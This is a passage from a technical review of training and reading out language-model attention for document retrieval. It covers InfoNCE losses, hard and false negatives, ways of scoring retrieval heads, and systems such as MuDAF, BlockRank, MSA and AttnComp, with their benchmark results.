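- *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* pairs each relevant page with one other page from the same document.
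- *HeadRank* (2026) uses documents with graded relevance and pairs those whose grades are next to each other, so that the model has to distinguish a good document from a slightly worse one.

Retrievers that turn each text into a separate vector can also use the documents for other questions in the same training batch as negatives. *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026) gives each of the 32 questions in a batch one relevant document and 15 hard negatives, so every question has 512 candidates. A loss on attention mass can't use the other questions' documents, because a head gives weight only to entries in its own context. Every extra negative lengthens that context, so the few that fit need to be well chosen.

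### When a negative is actually correct

A search for passages that closely resemble the correct one will also find correct passages that have no label. According to *ARHN* (2026), these false negatives arise because annotators label only some of the relevant passages and look only at candidates that earlier search systems returned.

A small temperature makes such mistakes more harmful. If the document with a mass of 0.25 in the ferry example were a second copy of the current timetable, it would still receive 82% of the downward push at a temperature of 0.05. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) describes a dilemma in which a low temperature separates items well but also pushes away negatives that really belong with the right item, and raising it reduces both effects. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) addresses this by adapting the temperature during training.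 The rule of Wang and colleagues could make the problem worse, because an unlabelled copy of the right passage would score almost as high as the labelled one, and the rule would then lower the temperature.

The usual remedy is to filter the negatives. The simplest filter discards the highest-ranked candidates, since these are the most likely to be correct. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) compared versions of this filter and found that dropping the top ten worked best. The paper's own method uses GPT-4o to compare each of 40 candidates with the right passage for completeness and accuracy, and removes those that match too well. If fewer than 30 remain, a language model writes new hard negatives. *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026) traces similar filters to earlier work with cross-encoders, models that read the question and a passage together. It reports that removing likely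 false negatives this way significantly improved retrieval on MS MARCO, a large collection of web search questions.

*KoVRE* (2026), a retriever for Korean documents, filters its negatives without a second model. It drops any negative that its own model scores more than 0.1 above the right page, and gives extra weight to the hard negatives that remain. But a negative can score that high either because it is actually correct or because the model is wrong about it. If a head mistook the day ferry for the night ferry, as in the earlier example, a rule like this would discard the day ferry, even though training ought to correct that mistake.

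Contrastive training may not help even when hard negatives are filtered. Tamber, Kazi and colleagues (2025), in *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short*, fine-tuned three strong retrievers with InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.01. They took hard negatives from the top 20 search results and removed any whose cross-encoder score was above 60% of the correct passage's score. Ranking quality fell in 17 of 18 comparisons across six test sets. A fourth retriever, not previously fine-tuned, improved on five of the six, so the method seems to help most when a model has a lot of room to improve.

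Tamber and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from treating every passage as simply right or wrong. When they also trained the retrievers to match the cross-encoder's graded scores for all 20 passages, and reduced the weight of InfoNCE to 0.1, ranking quality rose above its original level in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Ranking quality still fell on some other collections, including FEVER, a fact-checking test, where one retriever's score dropped from 86.3 to 80.0. These retrievers compare separate text vectors, so the finding isn't direct evidence about attention losses, but it suggests that labelling one document as right and a set of near misses as wrong may be too crude for training attention as well, especially when some of the near misses are partly relevant.

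### Several correct entries

Standard InfoNCE has one right entry in the numerator, so any other right entry in the sum counts as a competitor. Liu and colleagues avoid the conflict by putting only one right passage in each contrastive sample, even though questions of the kind they train on usually need two. Chen and colleagues instead give each right document its own term and leave the other right documents out of that term:

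$$L = -\frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{i \in P} \log \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{e^{s_i/T} + \sum_{j \in N} e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $P$ is the set of right documents and $N$ the set of wrong ones. Suppose that the documents with scores of 0.30 and 0.25 in the ferry example are both right. At a temperature of 0.05, their shares against the 28 irrelevant documents are 0.91 and 0.79. The loss raises both scores, and it raises the weaker one more than twice as strongly. Standard InfoNCE with only the first document labelled would push the second one down.

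This formula requires every right document to score higher than the wrong ones, so it suits questions that need all the right documents. It also works better with cosines than with attention masses. Two documents can both have a cosine close to 1, but their masses have to share a total of 1, so raising one still tends to lower the other. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* also has lists in which several of the 50 documents are right, and uses a grouped version of the loss that trains on them together.

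### Matching without using the match

InfoNCE trains queries and keys to match, but a match helps only if the vectors contain the information it depends on. *When Does Content-Based Routing Work?* (2026) tested this with a router that had to select tokens by their content. Contrastive training of the router's projections alone scored 1.6% with the projections then frozen and 2.2% with further fine-tuning, against a baseline of 1.2%. Designs that let tokens exchange information before routing, so that each token's vector recorded what it matched, reached 99.5%.

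The paper's explanation is that contrastive training of the projections trains only the comparison of queries with keys, not the later step that writes the result into the token's vector. MSA's router works on vectors that earlier attention layers have shaped, and MuDAF and BlockRank train the rest of the model together with the attention scores, so the problem affects them less fully. Even so, the same loss can succeed in one part of a model and fail in another, depending on what the vectors there already contain.

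## Which heads and layers should be trained?

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and anyone who adds an attention loss has to decide which heads to apply it to. Most researchers choose retrieval heads, which attend to the relevant part of the context even before any special training. They find these heads by running the model on examples where the right entry is known and scoring every head.

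### Scoring heads by what they copy

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scores attention heads using needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask the model about it. A head gets credit for a token of the answer if, as the model writes that token, the head's largest attention weight is on the same token in the hidden sentence. The head's score is the share of the sentence's tokens it gets credit for, averaged over about 600 tests.

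Wu and colleagues count a head as a retrieval head if its retrieval score is at least 0.1. In the models they studied, only 3 to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45 to 73% scored zero. Fine-tuned models largely kept the retrieval heads of their base models, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was above 0.8.

To check that models use these heads, Wu and colleagues masked them, which means removing their contribution to the running state. Masking the top 50, about 5% of all heads, dropped every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered scores far less. In one example, the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, but the masked model fluently recommended going to the beach.

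This score counts only word-for-word copying. If a model reads that the night ferry leaves at 22:40 and answers "at twenty to eleven", the head that retrieved the time gets no credit for it.

### Scoring heads by where the question attends

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score each head by its attention before the model starts to answer. They add up the head's attention weights from each question token to the relevant passages, then average these sums over the question's tokens. They call the highest-scoring heads QRHead. Finding these heads requires labels for the relevant passages but no answers, and 70 examples from a test of long chat histories were enough.

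In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by QRHead score are also among the top 32 by copying score. Masking the 32 QRHead heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the 32 copying heads hurt it much less, even though researchers had used that test to find them. One possible reason is that a model has to locate the right passage before it can copy from it, so copying heads are of little use once the heads that locate the passage are masked.

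Zhang and colleagues also changed the score used to choose heads and the data separately. They ranked search results by the attention of 16 heads of Llama-3.1-8B and measured ranking quality out of 100. Heads chosen with the copying score reached 43.4. Switching to the question-based score on the same needle tests raised this to 46.8, and replacing the needle tests with real search questions raised it to 47.5, so most of the improvement came from the score. The choice of heads is also fairly stable, since three separate samples of 128 questions produced top-64 lists with 51 to 53 heads in common.

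A head can attend strongly to the right passage but more strongly to a wrong one. Suppose one head gives 0.30 of its attention to this winter's timetable, the right passage, and 0.40 to last winter's, while another gives them 0.20 and 0.02. The question-based score is higher for the first head, but only the second ranks the right timetable first. In *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid this by scoring each head with the softmax share from InfoNCE, computed over one right passage and 49 hard negatives.

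The difference was largest on Quora, a test of finding duplicate questions that has many near-duplicates. With Qwen3-4B, adding up all heads gave a ranking quality of 71.3, compared with 61.0 for eight heads chosen by the question-based score and 81.2 for eight chosen by the contrastive score. Across 15 datasets, the contrastive score's average gain over the question-based score was smaller, between 0.8 and 3.8 points depending on the model. However, Tran and colleagues read the attention of their chosen heads without training them. A head that confuses two similar timetables is a poor choice for use without training, but it may be a good one to train, because it already attends to the right kind of passage.

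### Do the same heads retrieve throughout an answer?

All these scores average over many examples and give a fixed list of heads. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead recorded which heads were copying at each step as the model generated its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active at a typical step, but 238 were active at least once. On average, only 28% of the heads active in either of two consecutive steps were active in both.

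Some of this turnover may come from the strict definition, under which a head stops counting as active if its largest weight moves to a neighbouring token. But Lin and colleagues also found large changes when they instead measured the share of a head's attention on the supporting facts in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

They then ran each step of the needle test once to find the active heads, masked those heads, and ran the step again. This reduced accuracy much more than masking the same number of heads from a fixed list. The larger drop is partly expected because the procedure selects heads that have just copied the correct token. In a more practical test, they used the attention of five heads to select which parts of the context were available to the model. Choosing the heads again at each retrieval raised F1, a measure of word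 overlap with the correct answer, from 0.51 to 0.56 for Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.50 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, found more stability in which heads are active. They ranked heads by how strongly each attended to a single position in the prompt over the whole answer, and checked how early they could predict that ranking. Attention at the last prompt token correlated with the final ranking at 0.58, and attention at the first generated token at 0.77. In programming tasks, where an answer tends to open with formatting and keywords such as "def", the correlation was only 0.41 at the first generated token, but again 0.77 at the first token with real content. So the set of active heads changes mainly when the model goes from reading the prompt to writing the answer, and then stays much the same from one content token to the next.

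This matters for attention supervision because the usual losses apply at the end of the prompt. A head that finds the right passage there may not be one the model uses when it writes the answer.

### How MuDAF chooses and trains its heads

For MuDAF, Liu and colleagues scored each head by how well the passages it attended to matched the relevant ones. They used the 200 HotpotQA questions in LongBench, a benchmark of long inputs, and labelled the relevant passages by hand. They counted a passage as attended if the total attention from the last token of the prompt to that passage exceeded a threshold.

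Suppose a question has two relevant passages, and a head's attention exceeds the threshold on one of them and on one irrelevant passage. Precision is 0.5 because half of the passages above the threshold are relevant, and recall is 0.5 because one of the two relevant passages is above it. The head's F1 on that question, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is also 0.5. Its retrieval score is its average F1 over all the questions.

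The scores declined smoothly across heads, with no natural cutoff, so Liu and colleagues labeled the top 50 as retrieval heads. Some of these differed from the heads that needle tests find. Masking heads from the top 50 made Llama-3.1-8B's answers much worse on three sets of multi-passage questions, while masking copying heads or random heads had less effect. The needle test is therefore a poor guide to which heads matter for this kind of question.

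They chose eight heads to train by a weighted random draw, in which a head with retrieval score $R_h$ has the probability

$$P(h) = \frac{e^{R_h/0.05}}{\sum_{h'} e^{R_{h'}/0.05}}$$

A head with a score of 0.5 is about seven times as likely to be drawn as one with 0.4. Liu and colleagues report that always taking the highest-scoring heads was less robust than this random draw. The advantage of the random draw looks small, though. In a separate experiment, it gave an average F1 of 50.5, compared with 49.4 for the top eight heads.

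They trained all the parameters of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA's training set, with hard negatives added. The training combined the ordinary text loss with the contrastive loss on query and key vectors described earlier. The main baseline started from the same model but used only the text loss. They also tested Meta's instruction-tuned version, several other open models and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

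The table gives F1 between the model's answer and the correct one, out of 100. The first four datasets come from LongBench, and the two marked ZS come from another benchmark, ZeroSCROLLS. FILM-7B is an open model trained for long contexts.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMQA | MuSiQue | Qasper | MuSiQue (ZS) | Qasper (ZS) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text loss only | 46.8 | 50.5 | 28.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 41.6 | 37.8 |
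| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.7 | 44.0 | 32.8 | 44.7 | 29.1 | 51.8 | 42.8 |
| FILM-7B | 62.1 | 47.0 | 39.0 | 42.2 | 35.2 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4o | 68.3 | 49.5 | 39.8 | 46.1 | 59.5 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| MuDAF | 69.6 | 66.2 | 48.2 | 40.0 | 31.2 | 47.9 | 50.5 |

MuDAF beat ordinary fine-tuning on all six datasets and had the best score of any model on LongBench's three multi-passage datasets. The HotpotQA result deserves some caution, because the model was trained on other HotpotQA questions and its heads were selected partly using the test questions. But the gains over ordinary fine-tuning were also large on 2WikiMQA (15.7 points) and LongBench's MuSiQue (19.3 points), and neither was used for training or head selection.

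However, the baseline is weak. Ordinary fine-tuning on HotpotQA left the model worse at HotpotQA than Meta's instruction-tuned version, which suggests that a better fine-tuning recipe could have closed part of the gap with MuDAF. On average, MuDAF beats the baseline by 12.7 points and the instruction-tuned model by 7.7.

MuDAF also trails the instruction-tuned model on both versions of Qasper, where each question concerns a single document. On the ZeroSCROLLS version of MuSiQue, it scored 31.2, far below GPT-4o's 59.5. One in five questions there has no answer in the context, and the model is supposed to say so, which Liu and colleagues suggest may have affected the result. A contrastive loss always requires a correct passage, so it doesn't train a model to recognise when there isn't one.

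### What happened to the other heads

The training changed where the chosen heads attend. One head in layer 16 rose from 119th place to 3rd, and its retrieval score increased by 0.48, while ordinary fine-tuning barely changed its rank. Heads that were already strong improved less. Because the layer 16 head improved so much, the vectors reaching it probably already contained most of the information needed to recognise the right passage, but its queries and keys used that information poorly before training.

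Liu and colleagues also applied the loss to eight heads with retrieval scores near zero. These heads became somewhat better at finding the right passages, and the model's average F1 was 43.2. That is 5.4 points above ordinary fine-tuning, compared with MuDAF's gain of 12.7 points. The retrained heads may have begun to supply useful information, or the gain may have come from the layers below them, which the loss also trains. Masking these heads after training would help distinguish the two explanations, but the masking tests cover only the original model.

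Training components other than the attention matrices can improve retrieval, at least in some models, by changing the vectors that the heads receive. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained small models with heads of different widths, then continued training them on long texts with all query, key, value and output matrices frozen. The models with the widest heads gained 7.35 points on a retrieval benchmark, and unfreezing the matrices added another 2.32. The models with the narrowest heads gained nothing while the matrices were frozen.

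MuDAF's loss also affected heads it wasn't applied to. In layer 17, which contained three of the eight trained heads, every head's retrieval score rose. In layer 15, which contained none, most heads hardly changed and a few got worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that shared keys are responsible. Llama-3.1-8B computes only eight sets of keys per layer, and four heads use each set, so training one head's keys also changes what three others attend to.

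Shared keys can't fully explain this, though, because three trained heads share their keys with at most nine others, and layer 17 has at least 20 more heads. All heads in a layer also read the same input vectors, rescaled by a step specific to that layer, so a change to those inputs could help every head at once. Whatever the cause, a loss applied to a few heads also affects others in the layer, so it is less precise than it sounds.

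### How many heads to train

When Liu and colleagues trained the highest-scoring heads, average F1 rose from 40.5 with two heads to 44.7 with four and 49.4 with eight. With 16, 32 and 64 heads, it stayed between 48.6 and 50.0. It may have levelled off because a few heads can already retrieve what the answer needs, and additional heads only retrieve the same passage. The effect on neighbouring heads may also contribute, since training eight heads already improves many others.

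Applying the loss to all 1,024 heads made training unstable, and the model's performance collapsed. Liu and colleagues leave the cause to future research. It probably happened because most heads have other functions, such as tracking nearby words, which they can't perform if the loss forces them to attend to the relevant passage. Heads in the first layers also don't yet have the information needed to identify which passage answers the question.

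A different kind of training gives some evidence that the choice of heads matters. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) generated answers from a normal model and from a copy with its retrieval heads masked, then trained the model to prefer the normal answers, with no loss on attention weights. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a long-context benchmark rose from 46.4 to 48.7. When they masked random heads instead, it rose only to 47.0. For Qwen3-8B, however, masking random heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads at that length, 45.9 against 45.6. Ma and Okazaki found that models gain more when their retrieval ability is concentrated in a few heads, and in Qwen3-8B it is more spread out.

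Even for MuDAF's chosen heads, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't readily explain how changing one head's attention changes the answer, because other heads also contribute to the answer. Their retrieval scores show that attention lands on the right passages, and their F1 scores show that answers improve, but neither shows that those heads caused the improvement.

### Why the middle layers

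Several groups have found the strongest relevance signals in the middle layers of the network. Gupta and colleagues, who developed BlockRank, fine-tuned the 32-layer Mistral-7B to pick relevant documents, using only the text loss. At each layer, they measured how often the document receiving the most attention was the right one. The signal was weak in the first layers, became strongest between layers 12 and 24 as training progressed, and faded in the last layers.

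BlockRank applies its loss at layer 20, without picking out individual heads, and reports that any reasonable middle layer works about as well. MuDAF drew eight heads at random, all of them in layers 13, 16 and 17 of Llama-3.1-8B. Tran and colleagues found their contrastive heads in the middle layers of four models, and could delete the last half of the layers with almost no loss of ranking quality.

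This pattern fits how a transformer builds up information. In the early layers, the model has done little to combine individual words into the meaning of a question or passage. By the late layers, it has usually gathered the information it needs and is predicting the next word. If a head finds the passage in layer 31, almost no computation remains to make use of it. Most of the weak heads that Liu and colleagues trained were in layers 25 to 31, which may be one reason they helped less.

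Within the middle layers, the choice of heads may not matter much if the rest of the model is trained too. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* trains the whole model with a contrastive loss on 16 heads chosen with the question-based score. It reports that the results depend little on which heads are chosen, and that using heads from the middle layers does not reduce accuracy.

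### Which tokens should do the attending

A loss on attention must also specify which positions' queries it trains. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026), a method for reordering search results, makes this choice explicit by defining the attention mass on a document as a function of a set of query positions. Zhang and colleagues use every token of the question, MuDAF uses only the question's last token, and BlockRank uses a colon and an opening bracket just before the answer.

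In the models discussed here, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "When does the night ferry to Harwick leave?", the word "When" comes before "ferry" and "Harwick" and carries no information about them, so its attention can hardly favour the right timetable. Averaging attention over the whole question includes such early tokens, while the last token can draw on all the others. But an average depends less on the behaviour of any single token.

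In the Mistral model that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned, attention from the colon identified the right document much more often than attention from most words in the question. They suggest that the model has learned to predict a document's identifier after such a token, and attends to that document to do so. If so, the best tokens depend on the prompt's format, and a loss designed for one template may need different tokens in another.

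The position of the question also matters. MuDAF improves retrieval only when the question comes at the end of the input, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. With the question at the end, the model computes every passage's keys before it reads the question, so the keys can't depend on it. BlockRank's prompt states the question both before and after the documents. Without the question before the documents, BlockRank ranked the right document first in 24.2% of cases, down from 29.1%.

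## Can trained attention serve as the retrieval system itself?

Search systems often work in two stages. A fast retriever picks perhaps a hundred candidates from a large collection, and a slower model, called a reranker, puts them in order. A language model can rerank by writing out the identifiers of the best documents, one token at a time. With an attention readout, it doesn't have to write anything, because a program sorts the documents by their attention mass.

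### How BlockRank produces a ranking

BlockRank is a reranker built on this idea. Gupta and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-7B to pick documents in the ordinary way, and saw that the tokens of one document gave little attention to the other documents. BlockRank removes that attention altogether:

1. The instruction comes first and includes the question. Its tokens attend only to one another.
2. Each document's tokens attend to the instruction and to their own document, never to another document.
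3. The question appears again at the end, and its tokens attend to the whole prompt.
4. At layer 20 of 32, a program takes the attention from the colon and the opening bracket that introduce the answer, and adds up each document's attention mass.
5. The program sorts the documents by mass. Layers 21 to 32 don't need to run.

In an ordinary transformer, doubling the number of documents roughly quadruples the attention computation. In BlockRank it only doubles the computation, because each document's tokens attend only to their own document and the instruction. All documents also share the same position numbers, which start right after the instruction, so a document's place in the list doesn't affect how the model represents it.

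Gupta and colleagues trained BlockRank for one pass over the MS MARCO questions, with 30 candidates per question, a temperature of 0.05 and a λ of 0.1. The text loss trained it to write the correct document's identifier.

With 100 documents in the prompt, BlockRank was about 4.7 times as fast as the same Mistral model using ordinary attention and generating its answers. It ranked 500 documents, roughly 100,000 tokens, in 1.15 seconds and still put the right one first for 28.7% of questions. The ordinary model's figure fell to about 26.7% on lists longer than 100 documents. BlockRank is faster because it restricts attention and skips generation. The attention loss contributes to the speed only by making the attention readout accurate enough to use instead of a generated answer.

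On BEIR, a collection of varied search tasks, BlockRank reordered 100 documents per question and averaged 54.8 out of 100 for ranking quality across eleven datasets. The best rival, FIRST, which was trained on GPT-4 data, scored 54.3, and the retriever's original order scored 45.9. BlockRank was trained on one of the eleven datasets, MS MARCO. Without that dataset, BlockRank averages 55.5 and FIRST 55.3, so it is fairer to call the two equally good.

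The readout also loses accuracy when the questions come from a different dataset than the one used in training. A BlockRank model trained only on Natural Questions ranked the right document first for 18.2% of MS MARCO questions, compared with 29.1% for the model trained on MS MARCO and 13.1% for an instruction-tuned Mistral with no ranking training.

### What the attention loss contributed

Gupta and colleagues trained several versions with one or both losses and tested each version's written identifier and attention readout. The table gives the percentage of MS MARCO questions each version got right, with 50 candidates per question.

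| Version | Written identifier | Attention readout |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, text loss only | 28.7 | 27.6 |
| Ordinary attention, both losses | 28.7 | 28.1 |
| BlockRank, text loss only | 28.4 | 27.8 |
| BlockRank, attention loss only | 15.8 | 28.6 |
| BlockRank, both losses | 28.7 | 29.1 |

Adding the attention loss to BlockRank raised the readout's accuracy from 27.8% to 29.1%, but raised the written identifier's accuracy only from 28.4% to 28.7%. MS MARCO has 6,980 test questions, so these gains amount to about 90 and 20 questions, and the smaller one could easily be chance. With ordinary attention, adding the loss didn't improve the written identifier's accuracy. Training on the text loss alone produces a readout nearly as accurate as the best one, so most of the readout's accuracy doesn't come from the attention loss.

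The gap is widest for the version trained with only the attention loss, whose attention often picks the right document while its text gives another. This version was never trained to write identifiers. A loss at layer 20 also sends no gradient to the layers above it, so layers 21 to 32, which turn the result into text, are unchanged from the original Mistral. The version's written accuracy of 15.8% is close to the 13.1% of the instruction-tuned Mistral without ranking training. The result therefore shows that training a middle layer to attend to the right document doesn't train the later layers to use that information. It doesn't show that a model able to write the right identifier fails to use its own attention.

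With both losses, the two methods are almost equally accurate, but they could still answer different questions correctly. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the written identifier and the readout agree. Anyone who uses the readout to learn what the model would have written would need that number.

The readout has a clearer advantage when a user wants a ranked list instead of a single document. Mean reciprocal rank gives a question 1 point if the right document comes first, half a point if it comes second, a third if it comes third, and so on. On this measure, BlockRank scored 42.0 out of 100 with the readout and 40.0 with written lists. One reason may be that writing identifiers digit by digit distorts the lower ranks. When the ordinary fine-tuned model was confident in document 73, its next guesses tended to start with a 7 or end with a 3, although the documents were numbered at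 random.

### Rankings from a few trained heads

BlockRank changes the network and keeps a text loss, so the effect of attention training is hard to isolate. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* gives a cleaner comparison. Its model, QRRanker, is a Qwen3-4B trained only with a contrastive loss on the attention of 16 heads. Averaged over four datasets, a readout from such heads placed 50.3% of the relevant passages in the top three before training and 56.6% after. The figure also rose on the two datasets not used in training, from 90.2% to 95.1% on HotpotQA and from 23.7% to 32.2% on DetectiveQA, which contains questions about detective novels.

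A conventional reranker of the same size, trained on the same data, reached 51.6%. It scores each passage separately, whereas QRRanker processes all 50 together, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, the attention loss clearly improves the readout here.

A question may not contain the words needed to find its evidence. Suppose someone asks when the ferry to a certain poet's birthplace leaves, and the timetable lists it under Harwick, a name that isn't in the question. *Re³Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) has one model write out its reasoning about the question and the candidates. That reasoning might mention that the poet was born in Harwick. A second model then reads the same input followed by the reasoning, and a program adds up the attention from the reasoning tokens to each candidate in two of the second model's heads.

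Across nine benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 82.2 in ranking quality, compared with 79.1 for QRRanker. The two systems were trained on different data, so the reasoning may not explain the whole gain. The reasoning also loses much of the speed of a readout, because the model writes up to 1,024 tokens before scoring starts.

The choice of tokens whose attention the program reads also limits which requests it can follow. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) tested readouts from models without attention training and found that an instruction steered the ranking only if it was among those tokens. An instruction placed before the documents had almost no effect. A user who asks at the top of a prompt for documents that contradict a claim might therefore get documents that are only about the claim. Training on such requests might fix this, but a loss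 that only rewards attention to relevant documents would not train a model to follow them.

### How MSA searches 100 million tokens

BlockRank has to process every candidate again for each question, because the question comes before the documents. Leaving it out would let a system process the documents in advance but, as described earlier, makes BlockRank less accurate. Processing everything again is no obstacle for a shortlist of 500, but a large library needs another design. MSA, which Chen and colleagues built on Qwen3-4B, processes its documents before any question arrives:

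1. The model reads each document separately and computes its keys, values and routing keys. It averages each of these over chunks of 64 tokens and stores the averages.
2. When a question arrives, the router scores the stored documents as described earlier and selects the best 16.
3. The question's tokens attend to the averaged keys and values of those 16 documents.
4. The model writes the identifiers of the documents it needs. A program fetches their original text and adds it to the question.
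5. The process repeats from step 2 until the model has enough evidence and writes an answer.

Only the upper half of the network has routers. Chen and colleagues found that vectors in the early layers weren't abstract enough to match questions with documents, so the lower layers don't use the stored documents.

For 100 million tokens, the stored averages take up about 169 gigabytes, slightly more than two 80-gigabyte graphics processors can hold. The routing keys make up about a third of this. MSA keeps them on the processors because every search uses them, and leaves the rest in ordinary memory until it selects a document.

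Chen and colleagues first trained the model on 159 billion tokens of retrieval tasks, in which it had to write the identifiers of relevant documents. This stage began with the warm-up described earlier, in which the router's contrastive loss had ten times the weight of the text loss. They then fine-tuned the model on question answering, with contexts of 8,000 and later 64,000 tokens.

MSA depends on its contrastive loss more than BlockRank does. In MSA's equations, a routing score determines only whether a document is selected, and the ordinary keys then determine its attention weight. The text loss therefore sends no gradient to the routing matrices, so the contrastive loss has to train them.

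MSA's answers get only slightly worse as the store grows. A language model graded its answers to MS MARCO questions from 0 to 5, and the score fell from 4.02 with 16,000 tokens to 3.67 with 100 million, a loss of 8.8%. The unmodified Qwen3-4B had dropped below 1.5 by 512,000 tokens.

Chen and colleagues also compared MSA with systems that pair a separate retriever with a language model. MSA averaged 3.76 over nine question-answering datasets, while the best system using the same language model, Qwen3-4B, scored 3.37 and the best one using Qwen3-235B scored 3.58. MSA's lead over the Qwen3-235B system comes from MS MARCO and 2WikiMultiHopQA. On the other seven datasets, MSA averaged 3.63 and the Qwen3-235B system averaged 3.66. Matching a model almost 60 times its size is still impressive, but MSA was trained extensively for this task, while the other systems used their language models as released.

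### What MSA's ablation leaves open

Chen and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time from the version fine-tuned on 8,000-token contexts. The scores are averages over four datasets.

| Version | Score (0–5) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 3.69 |
| One round of retrieval only | 3.50 |
| No continued pre-training | 2.54 |
| No original text | 2.33 |

The drop to 2.54 could come from losing the router's contrastive loss, from losing 159 billion tokens of practice in naming relevant documents, or both, because this version skipped the whole continued pre-training stage. Separating the two effects would require a model trained on the same data without the contrastive loss, and Chen and colleagues don't report one.

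Removing the original text hurt performance even more. In that version, the model has to answer from keys and values averaged over 64 tokens, which probably blur details such as names and times. The router's selection is therefore not enough for good answers, and the model also has to read the documents in full. In MSA, attention narrows the search, and the model then selects which documents to read by writing their identifiers.

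### Soft weighting and hard selection

BlockRank's attention is soft, so the question's tokens give every document at least a little weight. MSA's router makes a hard selection, and any document it doesn't select gets a weight of exactly zero. In the first ferry example, the night ferry had an attention weight of 0.644 and the day ferry 0.237. If a router keeps only these two of the four entries, the softmax gives them 0.731 and 0.269.

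Hard selection prevents irrelevant entries from crowding out the right one. Adding a hundred irrelevant sentences lowered the night ferry's weight to 0.45 under soft attention, but it would have no effect under hard selection if the router rejected them all. But the head can't correct the router's mistakes. If the router keeps only the day ferry and the cafés, the day ferry gets a weight of 0.731 and the night ferry gets zero, even though the head would have ranked the night ferry first.

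Hard selection also guarantees by construction that an entry the router leaves out can't influence the output through that attention step. Soft attention doesn't guarantee this, because an entry with a small weight can still matter if its value vector is large.

But the guarantee covers only one step. MSA has routers in 18 layers, and a document rejected in one layer can be selected in another. Its full text can also enter the prompt if the model outputs the document's identifier. The model may also have learned the answer in its original training, as in the earlier Harwick example. Selection doesn't show that a document was used either, because MSA's router always picks 16 documents, even if only one is relevant.

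### Filtering documents for a separate reader

Trained attention gives a stronger guarantee when it selects documents before another model reads them. *AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) uses trained attention to filter 100 retrieved documents and passes only the ones it keeps to a separate reader model. A rejected document can't reach the reader through any layer, though the reader still has its own stored knowledge.

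The filter consists of the first 13 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and one extra attention layer, which starts as a copy of 16 heads from layer 14. Luo and colleagues freeze the 13 layers and train only the extra one, about 0.5% of the parameters. The training loss raises the attention mass on relevant documents and lowers it on the others. If no document is relevant, the loss moves attention to the instruction at the start of the prompt. This lets the filter reject every document, which MuDAF's contrastive loss provides no way to do.

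The number of documents the program keeps depends on the distribution of attention. The program starts with the instruction's mass and adds documents in order of decreasing mass until the total reaches 0.95 or the next document has less than 0.01. Suppose the instruction has a mass of 0.04, the ferry timetable 0.70, the directions to the terminal 0.23 and everything else 0.03. The program keeps the timetable, which brings the total to 0.74, and then the directions, which bring it to 0.97. If the instruction had a mass of 0.96, the program would keep no documents, because the total would already be above 0.95.

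Luo and colleagues got their labels by running the untrained filter on three random orderings of the documents and labelling a document relevant if the filter kept it every time. They accepted the labels only if a language model could answer the question from those documents. Much of the training thus teaches the attention layer to repeat its most consistent selections, in cases where they led to a correct answer.

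The filter shortened the text by a factor of 17. Average accuracy over five datasets rose from 42.3% when the reader received all 100 documents to 44.2% with the filter, and the total time per question fell from 2.18 to 1.07 seconds. But the gain in accuracy depends on the reader. A Qwen2.5 model designed for long contexts scored 43.4% with or without the filter.

Training mainly made the attention more concentrated, so the filter needed about a third as much text to reach the same accuracy. At a cutoff of 0.95, the trained and untrained filters both led to an accuracy of 44.2%, but the trained filter shortened the text by a factor of 17 and the untrained one by a factor of only 6. With a stricter cutoff, the untrained filter also shortened the text by a factor of 17, but accuracy fell to 42.3%.

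High attention on the instruction can also signal that retrieval has failed. Luo and colleagues define a confidence score as 1 minus the attention mass on the instruction. On HotpotQA, answers with a score below 0.1 had an average F1 of 0.13, while those above 0.9 averaged 0.91. But the correlation over all questions was only 0.35, so the score separates the extremes better than it predicts the quality of a single answer. It also reflects only the quality of the documents, so it can't detect when the reader misunderstands good ones.

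### Searching with the decoder's own queries

Hoffer, Blau and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval from Within*, train far fewer parameters. Their system, INTRA, uses T5Gemma2, which has an encoder that turns each passage into vectors once, in advance, and a decoder that attends to those vectors as it writes the answer. Hoffer and colleagues first taught the decoder to answer questions from passages. For the retrieval training, they froze the encoder and decoder and learned only 64 extra input vectors, called retrieval tokens, and a set of weights for combining the queries of different heads. These total about 164,000 parameters, in a model with billions.

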